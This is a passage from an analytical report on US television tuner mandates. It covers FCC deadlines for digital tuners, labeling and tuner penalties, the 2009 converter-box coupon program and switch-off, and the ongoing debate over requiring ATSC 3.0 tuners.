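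### Why the industry asked for an earlier deadline

The industry had fought the mandate in court, but it now asked for part of it to take effect sooner, because a rule covering every set would prevent manufacturers from losing sales to cheaper sets without digital tuners. The petition proposed dropping the interim requirement to equip half of medium sets and instead equipping all of them from March 2006, four months ahead of schedule.

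The offer was less generous than it looked. The table below gives the minimum number of medium sets that would have needed tuners between July 2005 and June 2006 under each plan. The figures are in months' worth of sales, assuming steady sales through the year.

| Plan for medium sets | Half | All | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing schedule | July 2005 to June 2006 | From July 2006 | 6 months |
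| CEA and retailers, petition | No half step | From March 2006 | 4 months |
| CEA and retailers, fallback offer of June 2005 | November 2005 to February 2006 | From March 2006 | 6 months |
| Motorola, if the FCC dropped the half step | No half step | From November 2005 | 8 months |
| Broadcasters' preferred plan | No half step | From July 2005 | 12 months |
| FCC's decision | July 2005 to February 2006 | From March 2006 | 8 months |

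The petition would have cut the minimum by a third. The actual reduction would have been larger, because about 40 percent of television sales came in the holiday season, before the March date. The CEA replied that shops would sell some sets with tuners anyway, and that manufacturers would raise output as the deadline approached.

Broadcasters conceded that phasing in a rule within one size of set might be inefficient, but they preferred tuners in half the sets to tuners in none. They worried that retailers would stock up on analog sets before March and keep selling them afterward. Public-safety groups, which were waiting for some of the television frequencies, also opposed the petition.

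In January the FCC had written that the half steps might be "impeding rather than promoting" digital tuners. Its order of June 9, 2005, *Requirements for Digital Television Receiving Capability* (2005), which had the same title as the January notice, nevertheless kept the half step for medium sets and moved the deadline for all medium sets to March 2006. The agency accepted that the half steps had caused some confusion, but it wanted tuners on sale for the holidays and the Super Bowl because someone who bought an analog set then would probably not buy another set for several years. Quoting comments filed by Chris Llana, a viewer from North Carolina, the FCC called every analog-only set sold "a blow to the DTV transition".

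The FCC was probably right that the 50 percent requirement would increase the number of sets with digital tuners. It required tuners in at least half the medium-sized sets a company shipped, when otherwise the company could have shipped only sets without them until March. The petitioners had a better argument about the cost of meeting the requirement, in unsold stock and forced discounts, but the FCC's discussion cites no figures on either.

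The FCC refused to set the deadline for all medium sets earlier than March. Manufacturers said they usually needed 18 months to respond to a new requirement, and TTE, which made RCA sets, said the longest wait was for parts. The FCC also accepted that companies unable to meet a deadline might stop making medium sets or sell monitors without tuners.

### The last stage

The FCC then proposed to move the final stage from July 2007 to the end of 2006, the target date for ending analog broadcasts. In an order published in the Federal Register (2005) that December, it chose March 1, 2007. Manufacturers were redesigning small sets around flat panels, and the agency feared that an earlier date would result in poor sets or drive some companies out of that part of the market. At the 2004 rate of sales, the four-month change brought roughly four million more small sets under the rule.

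The same order covered sets under 13 inches. Many of these ran on batteries and had no socket for a separate digital tuner, so they would be of little use once analog broadcasts ended. People also relied on them for news in emergencies. A mobile phone that could receive broadcast television channels needed a digital tuner too, but one that received the same programs over a phone network did not. The CEA welcomed the March date. Its spokesperson told TWICE that its statement deliberately left out the smallest sets.

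### Analog sets still in the shops

Like the 1962 Act, the tuner rule covered imports and interstate shipments. It applied to manufacturers and importers but not to retailers, so stores could keep selling the analog-only sets they had in stock on March 1, 2007, as TWICE reported.

Llana visited four chains two months after that date, and TV Technology's *TV Warning Order Issued* printed what he found. Sears was displaying more than 20 small analog models, the same as a month earlier. Circuit City had gone from about 35 models to about 20, and Best Buy had a handful. Wal-Mart had already put up analog-only warning labels, but it had also put them under many digital sets.

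The FCC had declined to require such labels in 2004 and 2005, hoping that companies would provide them voluntarily. The CEA announced a labeling program in March 2006, but few manufacturers or retailers took it up. In a survey by public television stations, 61 percent of people said they had "No Idea" that a transition was taking place. The FCC's *Second Periodic Review of the Commission's Rules and Policies* (2007) made labels compulsory.

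From May 25, 2007, anyone selling an analog-only set had to display a "Consumer Alert" on the screen or right beside it, and in any catalog or online listing. The alert had to say that the set would need a converter box to receive broadcasts after February 17, 2009, the date Congress had set for the end of analog service, but should keep working with cable, satellite and DVD players. The retailers' group had objected that labels describing what a product could not do would be misleading and interfere with selling.

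The tuner rule did not cover sales from a shop's own stock, so the FCC relied on its general authority over equipment that receives broadcasts to require the label. Judge Edwards's 2005 decision had limited that authority, but the FCC argued that the decision did not apply because the label concerned a set's ability to receive a broadcast, not what the set did with the program afterward.

The label would have been more useful between 2004 and early 2007, when manufacturers were still supplying new sets with and without digital tuners. Buyers who did not know the difference had to ask the sales staff, who often gave wrong answers about digital equipment, according to a 2002 government study that the FCC cited. Sharp, however, doubted that any amount of labeling could explain the need for a digital tuner while stores sold cheaper sets without one.

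### Penalties for missing labels

FCC inspectors began visiting stores as soon as the labeling rule took effect. Over about ten days, they found no retailer displaying the proper label on its analog-only sets, according to TV Technology's *Commission warns retailers on DTV labels*. The agency issued citations, which are formal warnings, and then inspected again. The first penalties were small. TV Technology's *FCC fines consumer electronics retailers for not labeling analog TV sets* reports a total of $96,000 for RadioShack and five other retailers.

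The FCC brought the larger cases in April 2008. Its *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2008), a formal proposal of a fine, sought $776,000 from Kmart and $320,000 from Sears, which had the same owner. Starting on June 12, 2007, FCC agents had found unlabeled analog models in 27 Kmart stores, in 16 Sears stores and on Sears's website. The FCC proposed $8,000 for each unlabeled model in each store, for a total of $1,096,000 across 137 violations. It took the $8,000 figure from earlier cases about labels on phones for people with hearing aids.

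Even the FCC had trouble telling the sets apart. Its staff had relied partly on retailers' websites to identify analog-only models, and the agency had to cancel some of the citations because staff had misidentified the models. It canceled another that it had sent to the wrong retailer.

On the same day, the agency proposed penalties for six other chains, bringing the total to $3.9 million, according to TV Technology's *FCC Issues $6 Million in DTV Fines*. TWICE reported a proposed penalty of $992,000 for Wal-Mart. FCC records list proposed penalties of $384,000 for Fry's (*Fry's Electronics, Inc*) and $280,000 for Best Buy (*Best Buy Co., Inc*). The retailers had 30 days to respond.

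By January 2009 the FCC had inspected retailers nearly 4,400 times and issued more than 350 citations. It reported more than $4.7 million in labeling penalties (FCC, 2009), but that figure combines settlements with fines the agency had only proposed, so retailers may have paid much less.

### Penalties for missing tuners

The FCC announced its first two tuner cases on May 30, 2007. A complaint had led it to Regent U.S.A., which had imported and shipped 2,179 sets without digital tuners, according to TV Technology's *Commission finds apparent violation of DTV tuner requirement*. The agency found the other company, Syntax-Brillian, by checking customs records. Importers must declare that their radio and television equipment meets the conditions for entry, and the customs service passes those declarations to the FCC.

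Syntax-Brillian shipped about 44,000 medium and large sets without digital tuners after the deadlines, and the FCC proposed a penalty of $2,899,575. The FCC calculated the penalty by the set rather than by the model because it considered a missing tuner more serious than other violations of its equipment rules. The rate began at $50 a set and rose with the number of sets. Commissioner Adelstein wrote in *Statement of Commissioner Jonathan S. Adelstein* that he hoped this scale would deter others.

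Syntax-Brillian said it had followed industry practice by labeling its sets "HD-ready". The FCC replied in its *Forfeiture Order and Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2008) that a label did not satisfy the requirement for a digital tuner, and that the exemption for monitors did not cover sets with analog tuners. The company also said that most of its violations fell between March and July 2006, because the FCC had moved the deadline up by four months. The FCC answered that by then the company should already have been preparing to equip half its medium sets.

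The final penalty covered 11,524 sets:

1,000 × $50 + 1,500 × $75 + 2,500 × $100 + 5,000 × $125 + 1,524 × $150 = $1,266,100

About two-thirds of the 44,000 sets fell outside the time limit for penalties. The FCC also removed from the count 3,370 sets that had not crossed a state line, and stopped treating a set's import and later shipment as two violations. It proposed a further $11,000 penalty because the company had given it incorrect information.

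The penalty came to about $110 for each set that counted toward it, but only $29 for each of the 44,000 sets. Zoran's 2005 estimate of $80 to $100 for a tuner was a retail price, and a manufacturer would have paid less. Even so, Syntax-Brillian may have saved more by leaving out the tuners than the FCC charged it. The FCC had also proposed almost as large a penalty for 137 missing labels at Kmart and Sears, although it called missing tuners the more serious offense.

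Some later cases involved products that few people would think of as televisions. In another *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2008), the FCC proposed a $357,900 penalty for Precor, which makes exercise machines. Hauppauge Computer Works sold circuit boards that let a computer receive television. According to TV Technology's *Hauppauge Fined for Ignoring FCC Correspondence*, the company argued that the boards were computer components rather than receivers, and that a customer could add a digital board to the same machine. The FCC disagreed and proposed a $175,000 penalty in a *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2009). Two and a half years later, the FCC (2011) settled the case and canceled the proposed penalty.

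The FCC's *DTV Tuner Enforcement Actions* (2009) lists three settlements on one day in September 2008, with ViewSonic, Sling Media and TTE. The FCC proposed a penalty against Hannspree in August 2008 and issued a final order in March 2009. A later version of the list, which runs to October 2009, names twelve companies.

That is a small number for a market of some 30 million sets a year, and Syntax-Brillian's 44,000 sets were about 0.1 percent of a year's sales. Most manufacturers probably complied, although the list includes only violations that the FCC detected and pursued. A rule covering every set was also easier to enforce than one covering half of them, because a single analog-only import for sale could reveal a violation, whereas checking the half requirement took a company's complete shipment figures.

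### Selling monitors instead

A manufacturer could also comply by removing the analog tuner and selling the set as a monitor. A monitor worked just as well for households that watched everything through a cable or satellite box.

There is little evidence that the mandate led manufacturers to make monitors without tuners. In 2005 the Association of Public Television Stations complained to the FCC that consumers were being steered toward such monitors. The CEA and the retailers warned that faster deadlines could lead some manufacturers to make more of them. They added that most screens by then showed cable, satellite, games and other material that didn't need a broadcast tuner. Each of these groups had an interest in the schedule, and the FCC's account of their comments doesn't include the number of monitors sold.

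Monitors also needed a box to tune analog cable channels, which an ordinary television could do by itself, and this probably limited their appeal. Even so, the exemption for monitors constrained how early the FCC could set its deadlines. The agency cited the risk of a switch to monitors when it rejected earlier dates for both medium and small sets.

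## Analog sets already in homes and the 2009 switch-off

The tuner rule did not cover the televisions people already owned. HDTV Magazine's *DTV Transition* (2008) put the number in American homes at about 346 million, or 3.1 per household. Manufacturers had sold 81.1 million digital sets from 1998 through 2007. Even if all of those had digital tuners and were still in use, more than three-quarters of the country's sets were analog.

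A February 2006 law replaced the old target date for ending full-power analog broadcasts with a firm deadline of February 17, 2009. Only analog sets that relied on an antenna would lose their channels. The law also created a subsidy for converter boxes.

### Homes that relied on an antenna

Nobody knew how many households the switch-off would affect, because the United States does not license television sets. In 2005 the CEA estimated that about 11 million were unprepared. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, suggested 21 million. The GAO told a House subcommittee that nearly half of those 21 million households had incomes under $30,000.

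A GAO survey in the spring of 2008 found that 15 percent of households relied entirely on an antenna and another 21 percent had cable or satellite but used an antenna for at least one set (Goldstein 2008, *Digital Television Transition*). The broadcasters' association counted 69 million analog sets that would need attention, 24 million of them in homes with cable or satellite.

Nielsen, the audience-research company, tracked the sets in a national sample of homes. It called sets "ready" if they had a cable or satellite connection, a converter or a built-in digital tuner. Nielsen's *The February 2009 Digital Television Transition* (2008) reports that 9.4 percent of households had no ready set on April 30, 2008, and another 12.6 percent had some sets that were ready and some that were not.

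The two surveys together give a rough limit on what the tuner rule had achieved by then. If 15 percent of homes had only an antenna and 9.4 percent had no ready set, about 6 million antenna-only homes must have had a digital tuner or a converter. Households had used about a million converter coupons by that date, so at least 5 million of these homes, roughly a third of all antenna-only homes, were ready without a coupon. Some of them would have bought a digital set without the rule, and sampling error in the GAO survey could shift the estimate by millions. One would expect a small effect, since the rule had covered every new set only since March 2007.

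### How the coupon program worked

A converter box sits between the antenna and an old television. It tunes in a digital station, decodes the signal and converts it to analog so the set can display it, though not in high definition. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, ran the subsidy and decided which boxes qualified. Its final report, *Outside the Box* (2010), describes minimum standards for sensitivity and for rejecting interference. The FCC's laboratory ran about 300 tests on each model. The FCC had not set these reception requirements for televisions, even those that cost far more than a $50 converter box.

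More than 2,100 low-power stations did not have to switch to digital in 2009, and many converter boxes blocked their analog signals. A group representing these stations argued that such boxes violated the 1962 Act and asked a federal appeals court to make the FCC stop the boxes' sale. The court dismissed the case in May 2008, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Transition to Digital Television*. NTIA allowed manufacturers to let analog signals through but did not require it, citing cost and possible interference.

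Households could apply for coupons from January 1, 2008. NTIA mailed each household up to two, as plastic cards that expired after 90 days. Each card took $40 off the price of one converter box, and the Treasury repaid the store within days. Boxes cost $40 to $70, so the buyer paid no more than $30. NTIA had first proposed to limit coupons to antenna-only households, but it could not verify which households those were. It opened the first $890 million to all households and reserved the next $450 million for those that certified they had no pay television.

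The coupon program's original budget was $1.5 billion, of which up to $160 million could go to administration. The remaining $1.34 billion was enough for 33.5 million coupons. The money came from auctioning the frequencies that television stations were giving up, so the coupons were funded by the companies that bought those frequencies rather than by people buying television sets.

The coupon program was slow at first. Applicants who requested coupons on February 18, 2008 waited an average of 38 days for NTIA to mail them, but the average wait had fallen to nine days by May and June. In September, GAO's *Digital Television Transition* (2008) warned that NTIA had no specific plan for a late rush. In November and December, 6.6 million households requested 12.2 million coupons. On January 4, 2009, the program reached its funding ceiling and NTIA started a waiting list. By February 18, the list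 had grown to 4.2 million coupons for 2.3 million households, according to NTIA (2009).

NTIA had not spent the $1.34 billion. It had to set aside $40 for every coupon it mailed, and could reuse the money only if the coupon expired. By February 18 people had redeemed 24.1 million coupons, worth $964 million. NTIA was holding most of the other $376 million for unused coupons, and almost half of all coupons expired over the life of the program. Broadcasting & Cable's *Government Exceeds Original Converter Box Coupon Funding Limit* reported that redemptions passed 33.5 million, the number the $1.34 billion could cover, only in July 2009. The waiting list therefore resulted largely from the accounting rule. Carlos Gutierrez, the outgoing commerce secretary, asked Congress for $250 million in extra spending authority so that NTIA could mail the coupons at once. Congress provided $650 million in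 the economic stimulus law of February 2009, and NTIA cleared the list on March 21.

NTIA approved 34.8 million applications and mailed 64.1 million coupons, of which people redeemed almost 35 million. About $455 million was left when the program ended that November, according to TV Tech's *DTV Converter Box Coupon Program Officially Ends*. The program had $2.15 billion available, so it cost about $1.7 billion, including $1.4 billion for the coupons themselves. Most of the rest went to administration and publicity, and about $71 million went to the FCC, according to NTIA's *FY 2011 Budget in Brief*. In 2005 the GAO had warned that a subsidy could cost more than $10 billion, according to TV Tech's *GAO tells Congress set-top box subsidy could exceed $10 billion*.

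### The delay and the day itself

Because of the waiting list, President-elect Obama's transition team asked Congress on January 8, 2009, to postpone the switch-off. Supporters wanted time to fund the coupons, staff the help lines and fix reception problems. Opponents replied that broadcasters had spent more than a year telling people to prepare for February 17, that stations would have to pay for two transmitters for longer, and that emergency services and wireless companies were waiting for the frequencies. The House rejected the bill on January 28 under a procedure that required a two-thirds majority, then passed it on February 4. The bill moved the switch-off to June 12.

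The law let stations end analog broadcasts before the new deadline if they met the FCC's conditions. The FCC's *DTV Call Centers Field Over 28,000 Calls Tuesday* (2009) reports that 421 did so on the original date. About 790 had stopped by June 12, but most network stations in large cities waited until the new deadline.

The other 971 stations ended analog service on June 12. The FCC's help line received 317,450 calls that day, and its 4,000 agents answered after an average wait of 4.6 minutes. According to the FCC's *Full-Power TV Broadcasters Go All-Digital* (2009), nearly 30 percent of the calls that agents handled were about operating a converter. Most of those callers only had to rescan for channels, because stations had changed frequencies. Nakashima (2009) reported in *700,000 callers phone digital TV hot line* that about a third of all calls concerned coupons, which suggested that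 at least 100,000 people still lacked the right equipment. In 87 markets at least one station kept an analog signal on the air to tell viewers what had happened and whom to call.

Poor reception caused more lasting trouble than missing equipment. An analog picture grows snowy as the signal weakens, but a digital one stays clear until it disappears. The FCC estimated that about 5 percent of antenna viewers might need a new antenna for this reason. It also listed 401 stations whose digital signals would not reach at least 2 percent of the people their analog signals had reached. Stations that moved their digital broadcasts from UHF to VHF lost the most viewers, partly because some households had antennas that did not pick up both bands. This reversed the usual pattern, in which UHF was harder to receive.

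The delay reduced the number of homes that lost service. According to Nielsen figures reprinted by the Congressional Research Service, 4.4 percent of households, or about 5 million, had no ready set on February 15. By June 7 the share had fallen to 2.5 percent, or 2.8 million. Younger households were more likely to be unready than the older ones officials had worried about. On June 7, 4.6 percent of households in Nielsen's under-35 group were unready, compared with 1.3 percent in its over-55 group (Nielsen 2009). The share was 5.1 percent for African American households and 1.9 percent for white ones.

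### Tuners and converters compared on cost

Estimating the cost per household requires several assumptions. About 30 million new sets a year came under the full tuner rule from March 2007, or about 68 million by June 2009. Adding 17 million medium and large sets from the year before brings the total to 85 million, excluding the earlier stages, when only some sets needed tuners. One assumption is that a tuner added an average of $50 to the price of a set. Another is that people watched broadcasts on 30 percent of the sets, the share implied by the FCC's 2002 figures. The assumption most favorable to the rule is that each set used for broadcasts went to a different household.

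For the coupon program, suppose that buyers added an average of $15 to each coupon and that households that redeemed coupons used 1.84 each, the average number NTIA mailed to each approved household.

| | Tuner rule | Coupon program |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | 85 million sets | 34.9 million boxes |
| Total cost | $4.3 billion | $2.2 billion |
| Households reached | 25.5 million | 19 million |
| Cost per household reached | $167 | $117 |

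The result depends on the price of the tuner. The two programs cost the same per household if a tuner added about $35, and the tuner rule was cheaper at $25. The table also treats every household that redeemed a coupon as needing a box. In the GAO's survey, 15 percent of households whose sets all had cable or satellite said they would buy a converter anyway, and NTIA heard of people who never connected theirs. If a quarter of the households did not need their boxes, the coupon program's cost rises to about $156 for each household that did.

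A built-in tuner was also a better product because it came with a new screen and could last ten years or more, while a converter was useful only as long as the old set kept working. But households could decide for themselves whether they needed a converter.

### The mandate, the subsidy and the date

Nielsen's readiness figures make it possible to compare how quickly households prepared when a deadline was close and when it was not.

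| Period | Homes with no ready set | Average fall per week | Coupon supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| June to December 2008 | 9.6% to 6.8% | 0.1 points | Available |
| February 1 to 15, 2009 | 5.1% to 4.4% | 0.35 points | Waiting list |
| March 29 to June 7, 2009 | 3.4% to 2.5% | 0.1 points | Available, with faster mail |
| June 7 to 28, 2009 | 2.5% to 1.5% | 0.3 points | Available |

Households prepared about three times as fast around the February and June switch-off dates as in the months between. In early February new applicants could not get coupons promptly, although many people already had some. In April and May coupons were plentiful, but progress was slow. The slow spring pace cannot be explained by only the most reluctant households being left, because the pace tripled in June. Most of the evidence therefore suggests that the date was the main reason people acted when they did. By October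 only 0.5 percent of homes were unready.

The coupons had more influence on what people did. Of the sets that became ready in the last few months before June 12, 77 percent got a converter, 19 percent got cable and 4 percent got satellite, according to *The Digital Television Switch* (Erichson 2009). In the early months, most homes that made the change had chosen cable or satellite. The subsidy also led companies to make cheap boxes, the first of which reached stores about eleven months after NTIA published its rules. Without them, the deadline would have forced poorer households to buy a new television, pay a monthly bill or lose their channels, and Congress might well have postponed the date again.

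The mandate's contribution to readiness is the hardest to measure. Nielsen's definition of "ready" groups built-in tuners together with cable, satellite and converters, and its figures on how sets became ready leave out old sets that people replaced. Next TV reported that in a CEA survey before the switch, 23 percent of people with analog sets and only an antenna planned to buy a digital television, 33 percent planned to use a coupon, and 22 percent planned to get cable or satellite. Some of those new televisions would have had digital tuners even without the rule.

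The mandate probably helped more by keeping the problem from growing. If half of those 85 million sets would otherwise have been analog-only, and people used an antenna with 30 percent of those, nearly 13 million more sets would have needed converters by June 2009, more than a third of the number the program subsidized.

The deadline, the subsidy and the mandate all applied nationwide, so no region shows the effect of one without the others. The nearest thing to an experiment was in Wilmington, North Carolina, where most stations ended analog broadcasts on September 8, 2008, five months ahead of everyone else. About 14,000 homes there relied on an antenna. The FCC received 1,828 calls in the first five days, only 5 percent from people who had not known about the switch. Wilmington had an earlier date but the same subsidy and mandate, and the FCC gave the city far more help than it could offer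 nationwide. The early switch therefore suggests that a community could finish early if it had to, but not that a deadline alone would have been enough.

Cable and satellite did more to limit the disruption than the tuner mandate, the coupons or the deadline. Most subscribers had signed up for reasons unrelated to the transition. The three policies were needed mainly for the 15 percent of homes that did not subscribe and for spare sets in homes that did.

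## ATSC 3.0: a new standard without a tuner requirement

In November 2017 the FCC allowed television stations to start using a new standard, ATSC 3.0 (marketed as NextGen TV), which digital sets from the 2009 transition cannot receive. Broadcasters again needed viewers to replace their equipment. The FCC could have used the 1962 Act to require new tuners, but it chose not to, and nine years later it still had not done so. ATSC 3.0 therefore gives some idea of how a television standard spreads when manufacturers don't have to support it.

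### What ATSC 3.0 adds

ATSC 1.0 sends its data in a single signal, but ATSC 3.0 divides the data among thousands of narrow signals within the same 6-megahertz channel. It also uses a newer video compression method and sends everything in Internet packets. An ATSC 1.0 set can tune to the right frequency, but its chips cannot recover the data or decompress the picture. A software update cannot add the missing circuits, so the owner needs a new set or a converter.

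The FCC's *Fifth Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2025) lists the benefits that supporters expect, including sharper pictures, better sound, reception on mobile devices, and emergency alerts that stations can aim at one neighborhood and use to wake a sleeping device. The FCC's planning for ATSC 1.0 assumed that a signal had to be 15.2 decibels stronger than the noise. An ATSC 3.0 station can adjust this threshold, sending less data to reach sets with a weaker signal or more data to sets with a stronger one. It can also sell part of its capacity for delivering data to businesses. Gray Media, which owns stations, cited a forecast that this could bring in $8.7 billion a year.

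Viewers have so far seen little of this, largely because of how stations share channels. In the 1990s the FCC gave each station a second channel for digital broadcasts, but it had none to give for ATSC 3.0. A station cannot transmit in both standards on one channel, so stations in the same city cooperate. One station, which broadcasters call a "lighthouse," converts to ATSC 3.0 and carries the main programs of several others, while they carry its programs in the old standard. Each participant gets only part of the lighthouse's capacity, and an FCC rule requires its main program to be substantially the same in both standards, so an ATSC 3.0 tuner mostly receives the programs that an ATSC 1.0 tuner already received.

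### From a joint petition to a request for a mandate

The industry had promised that the change would not need a mandate. ATSC (2016), the body that writes the standards, announced that broadcasters and manufacturers had jointly asked the FCC in April 2016 to permit ATSC 3.0 on a voluntary, market-driven basis. The petitioners included the National Association of Broadcasters (NAB) and the Consumer Technology Association (CTA), the manufacturers' group that had fought the 2002 mandate under an earlier name.

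The FCC agreed the next year, in an order published in the Federal Register as *Authorizing Permissive Use of the "Next Generation" Broadcast Television Standard* (2018). Full-power stations that adopted ATSC 3.0 had to keep simulcasting their main program in ATSC 1.0. The FCC concluded that the 1962 Act left it free to decide when to require a new kind of receiver. It saw no need to do so while stations were converting voluntarily and would keep transmitting in ATSC 1.0 indefinitely. It therefore wrote an exemption for ATSC 3.0 into the tuner rule. This was reasonable in 2017, since buyers of sets without the new tuner would not lose any channels.

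In February 2025 the broadcasters' association NAB warned in its *Petition for Rulemaking* that "the transition risks stalling". It asked the FCC to end full-power ATSC 1.0 broadcasts in February 2028 in the 55 largest markets, which have about 70 percent of viewers, and in February 2030 everywhere else. It also asked the FCC to require an ATSC 3.0 tuner in every new set. Under the proposal, manufacturers could drop the older tuner once ATSC 1.0 broadcasts had ended.

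The CTA objected that this broke the 2016 agreement, which had ruled out mandatory timelines for either industry. NAB had just led two years of talks on the transition, and according to the CTA, the working group on how to complete it had not recommended a tuner mandate.

In a proposal approved by vote on October 28, 2025, the FCC tentatively concluded that each station should be free to stop simulcasting when it chose. It asked whether to require tuners but did not propose doing so. The proposal differed from what either side wanted. TV Tech's *FCC Approves NextGen TV Proposal to Give Broadcasters More Flexibility* noted that large broadcasters had wanted both a tuner mandate and a firm end date. The Federal Register printed the document, the FCC's *Authorizing Permissive Use of the "Next Generation" Broadcast Television Standard* (2025), under "Proposed Rules," although some news reports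 treated the vote as a final decision. The FCC accepted comments until January 20, 2026, and replies until February 18, according to its *Comment Dates Set for Fifth FNPRM of Next Gen TV Proceeding* (2025).

One FCC proposal would have extended the existing tuner mandate as a side effect. ATSC 1.0 stations use MPEG-2, an older compression method, and the FCC proposed letting simulcasting stations use the more efficient MPEG-4 for their secondary channels, which would leave more room for ATSC 3.0. But the tuner rule requires sets to receive whatever the digital standard includes, so manufacturers would have had to support MPEG-4 unless the FCC made an exception. The agency thought virtually all new sets already supported it. The CTA replied that a set able to decode MPEG-4 from a streaming service might not be able to do so through its tuner. Owners of converter boxes from the 2009 coupon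 program could also lose the secondary channels.

Some members of Congress wanted the FCC to move faster, and in a letter of March 27, 2026, they urged the commissioners to complete the transition (Office of Rep. Alford, 2026). The Office of Rep. Wied (2026) released what appears to be the same letter, dated March 16. Neither letter binds the FCC, whereas in 2006 Congress passed a law ending analog television.

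### Sales without a mandate

Manufacturers had sold more than 14 million ATSC 3.0 sets and 300,000 separate converters in the United States by the end of 2024. The country has about 125 million television households, so if each set had gone to a different home, about 11 percent of households would have had one. Weigel Broadcasting, a station owner that opposes a rapid switch, estimated that ATSC 3.0 sets made up about 6 percent of all televisions in use in early 2026, according to CTA's *Reply Comments of Consumer Technology Association*.

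Those results are better than those for digital tuners in 2001, when a year's sales equaled 0.2 percent of households, but they are probably a poor measure of demand. Manufacturers often put the new tuner in sets that people buy for other reasons, and only 22 percent of adults in a CTA survey said they had ever seen the NextGen TV logo. Converter sales are a better measure, because a converter has little use except to receive the broadcasts. According to Nielsen, just over 18 percent of television households, or about 22 million, have at least one set that receives broadcasts over the air. The 300,000 converters would have reached about 1 percent of them.

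Stations have also slowed their adoption of ATSC 3.0. Full-power service is available in more than 80 markets, which contain over 70 percent of the population, but the FCC found that only seven of those markets had been added since January 2024. The agency knew of no cable or satellite company carrying the new signals. DirecTV told the FCC that suitable receivers cost roughly $8,000 for each program feed.

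The CTA expects more than half of the sets sold each year to have ATSC 3.0 tuners by 2028 without FCC action. If it is right, a mandate would change fewer than half of new sets. The CTA made this forecast while arguing that a mandate was unnecessary, but it has the best access to manufacturers' plans.

### The price of the tuner

The most widely cited estimate of the tuner's cost, $80 a set, comes from a very small sample. In March 2025 CTA staff searched one national retailer for 55-inch sets of a particular screen type and found eight models. CTA's *Comments of Consumer Technology Association* (2026) gives the average prices with and without the two most expensive models, so readers can calculate the price of those two.

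| Models compared | ATSC 1.0 only | With ATSC 3.0 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight | $676 (5 sets) | $833 (3 sets) | $157 |
| Without the two most expensive | $520 (4 sets) | $600 (2 sets) | $80 |
| The two most expensive | about $1,300 (1 set) | about $1,300 (1 set) | about zero |

The $80 figure therefore comes from comparing two models with the new tuner to four without it. The models may also have differed in other ways, such as brand or picture quality. At the top of the range, the set with the ATSC 3.0 tuner cost no more than the one without it. The tuner itself probably adds some cost, but the sample does not show how much.

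The CTA attributes the higher price to an additional chip, a more powerful processor, software, testing and patent royalties. It expects mass production to spread the fixed costs over more sets without narrowing the gap much, while NAB expects mass production to lower prices. The manufacturers' group wrongly predicted in 2002 that digital tuners would stay expensive, so its forecast deserves some skepticism. Its point about patents is stronger. Patent holders usually charge a royalty on every set, which need not fall as production rises. Companies with patents on ATSC 3.0 have promised to license them on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, but that promise does not set the royalty. A mandate would also weaken manufacturers' position in negotiations, because they could no longer respond to a high royalty by leaving the tuner out.

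The comparison between built-in tuners and converters is less favorable to a mandate than it was in 2002. Putting a tuner in every set is cheaper than supplying converters only if the share of new sets used for broadcasts exceeds the tuner's price divided by the converter's. Nielsen's 18 percent is a generous estimate of that share, since many of those homes also have sets without an antenna. At 18 percent, an $80 tuner would be cheaper only if a converter cost more than $444. One commenter told the FCC of promises of a $40 converter. At that price, the built-in tuner would have to cost about $7 or less.

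In January 2026, Pearl TV, a group of large station owners, announced a program to bring inexpensive converters to market later that year. If the program succeeds, it will help antenna viewers and make a tuner mandate harder to justify.

### Who would pay and who would benefit

About 8 percent of viewers rely on an antenna alone, according to the CTA, and broadcasters also put the share of households that depend on one below 10 percent. That share was about 15 percent in 2008, before the analog switch-off. Under a mandate, more than four in five households would pay for a tuner they have no use for. Many people who do need the tuner would have trouble affording a more expensive set, since the median income of antenna-only homes that do not use video-on-demand services is just over $24,000.

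The 2003 decision on digital tuners allows the FCC to make some buyers pay for a feature they do not want, so the shrinking audience matters more to whether the agency should require ATSC 3.0 tuners than to whether it legally can. The CTA argues that the FCC lacks that power because a nationwide mandate is a major question that only Congress can decide, but a court in Washington would probably start from the 2003 decision.

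NAB answers that people who buy a television expect it to receive broadcasts. In its *Comments of the National Association of Broadcasters* (2026), NAB adds that wireless companies can influence phone design through their dealings with manufacturers, while stations have to rely on whatever sets are in the shops. Hisense, Panasonic, Samsung, Sony and TCL were already selling sets with ATSC 3.0, which shows that manufacturers can build them. Gary Shapiro, the CTA's chief executive, argued that a mandate would remove any reason to advertise the feature, because every competitor would have it too.

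The benefit to the wider public is also less clear than in 2002. The switch to digital freed frequencies for other users, but stations that switch to ATSC 3.0 keep their channels and may earn money from data services. NAB says the standard would improve emergency alerts and provide a backup for satellite navigation, which could benefit people who never watch a broadcast. NAB has not estimated the value of either, and it is unclear how much the navigation service depends on tuners in televisions. Public Knowledge (2026), a consumer group, reported that earlier commenters thought the benefits would go mainly to broadcasters and their commercial partners.

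### Czarnecki's game and the value of a date

NAB calls the problem the same "vicious cycle" that Congress identified in 1962 and the FCC cited in 2002. Manufacturers wait for demand, viewers wait for something new to watch, and stations can offer little that is new until they stop simulcasting.

In September 2026 Edward Czarnecki, a vice president at Digital Alert Systems and a board member of ATSC, filed a game-theoretic analysis of this problem with the FCC as an individual. *Edward Czarnecki Uses Game Theory to Assess ATSC 3.0 Transition Policies* (Winslow, 2026) reports that he compared a market-driven transition with no required date, a nearer target date and a later one. In his model, the decisions of broadcasters, manufacturers, consumers and regulators depend on one another. Czarnecki concluded that an indefinite transition was the "policy structure least able to address the coordination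 problem identified in the model".

An example with invented numbers (not Czarnecki's) shows why a firm date for ending ATSC 1.0 might matter. Suppose an antenna household would pay $200 to keep its channels over the life of a new set, and an ATSC 3.0 tuner adds $80 to the price. The tuner is worth almost nothing to that household while stations simulcast, so the household would buy it only if it saw at least a 40 percent chance (80/200) that ATSC 1.0 will end early in the set's life. A firm date makes that nearly certain, so manufacturers could expect to sell the tuner. A household that never uses an antenna would still refuse it. A date could therefore put tuners into most of the sets that need them without requiring them in the rest.

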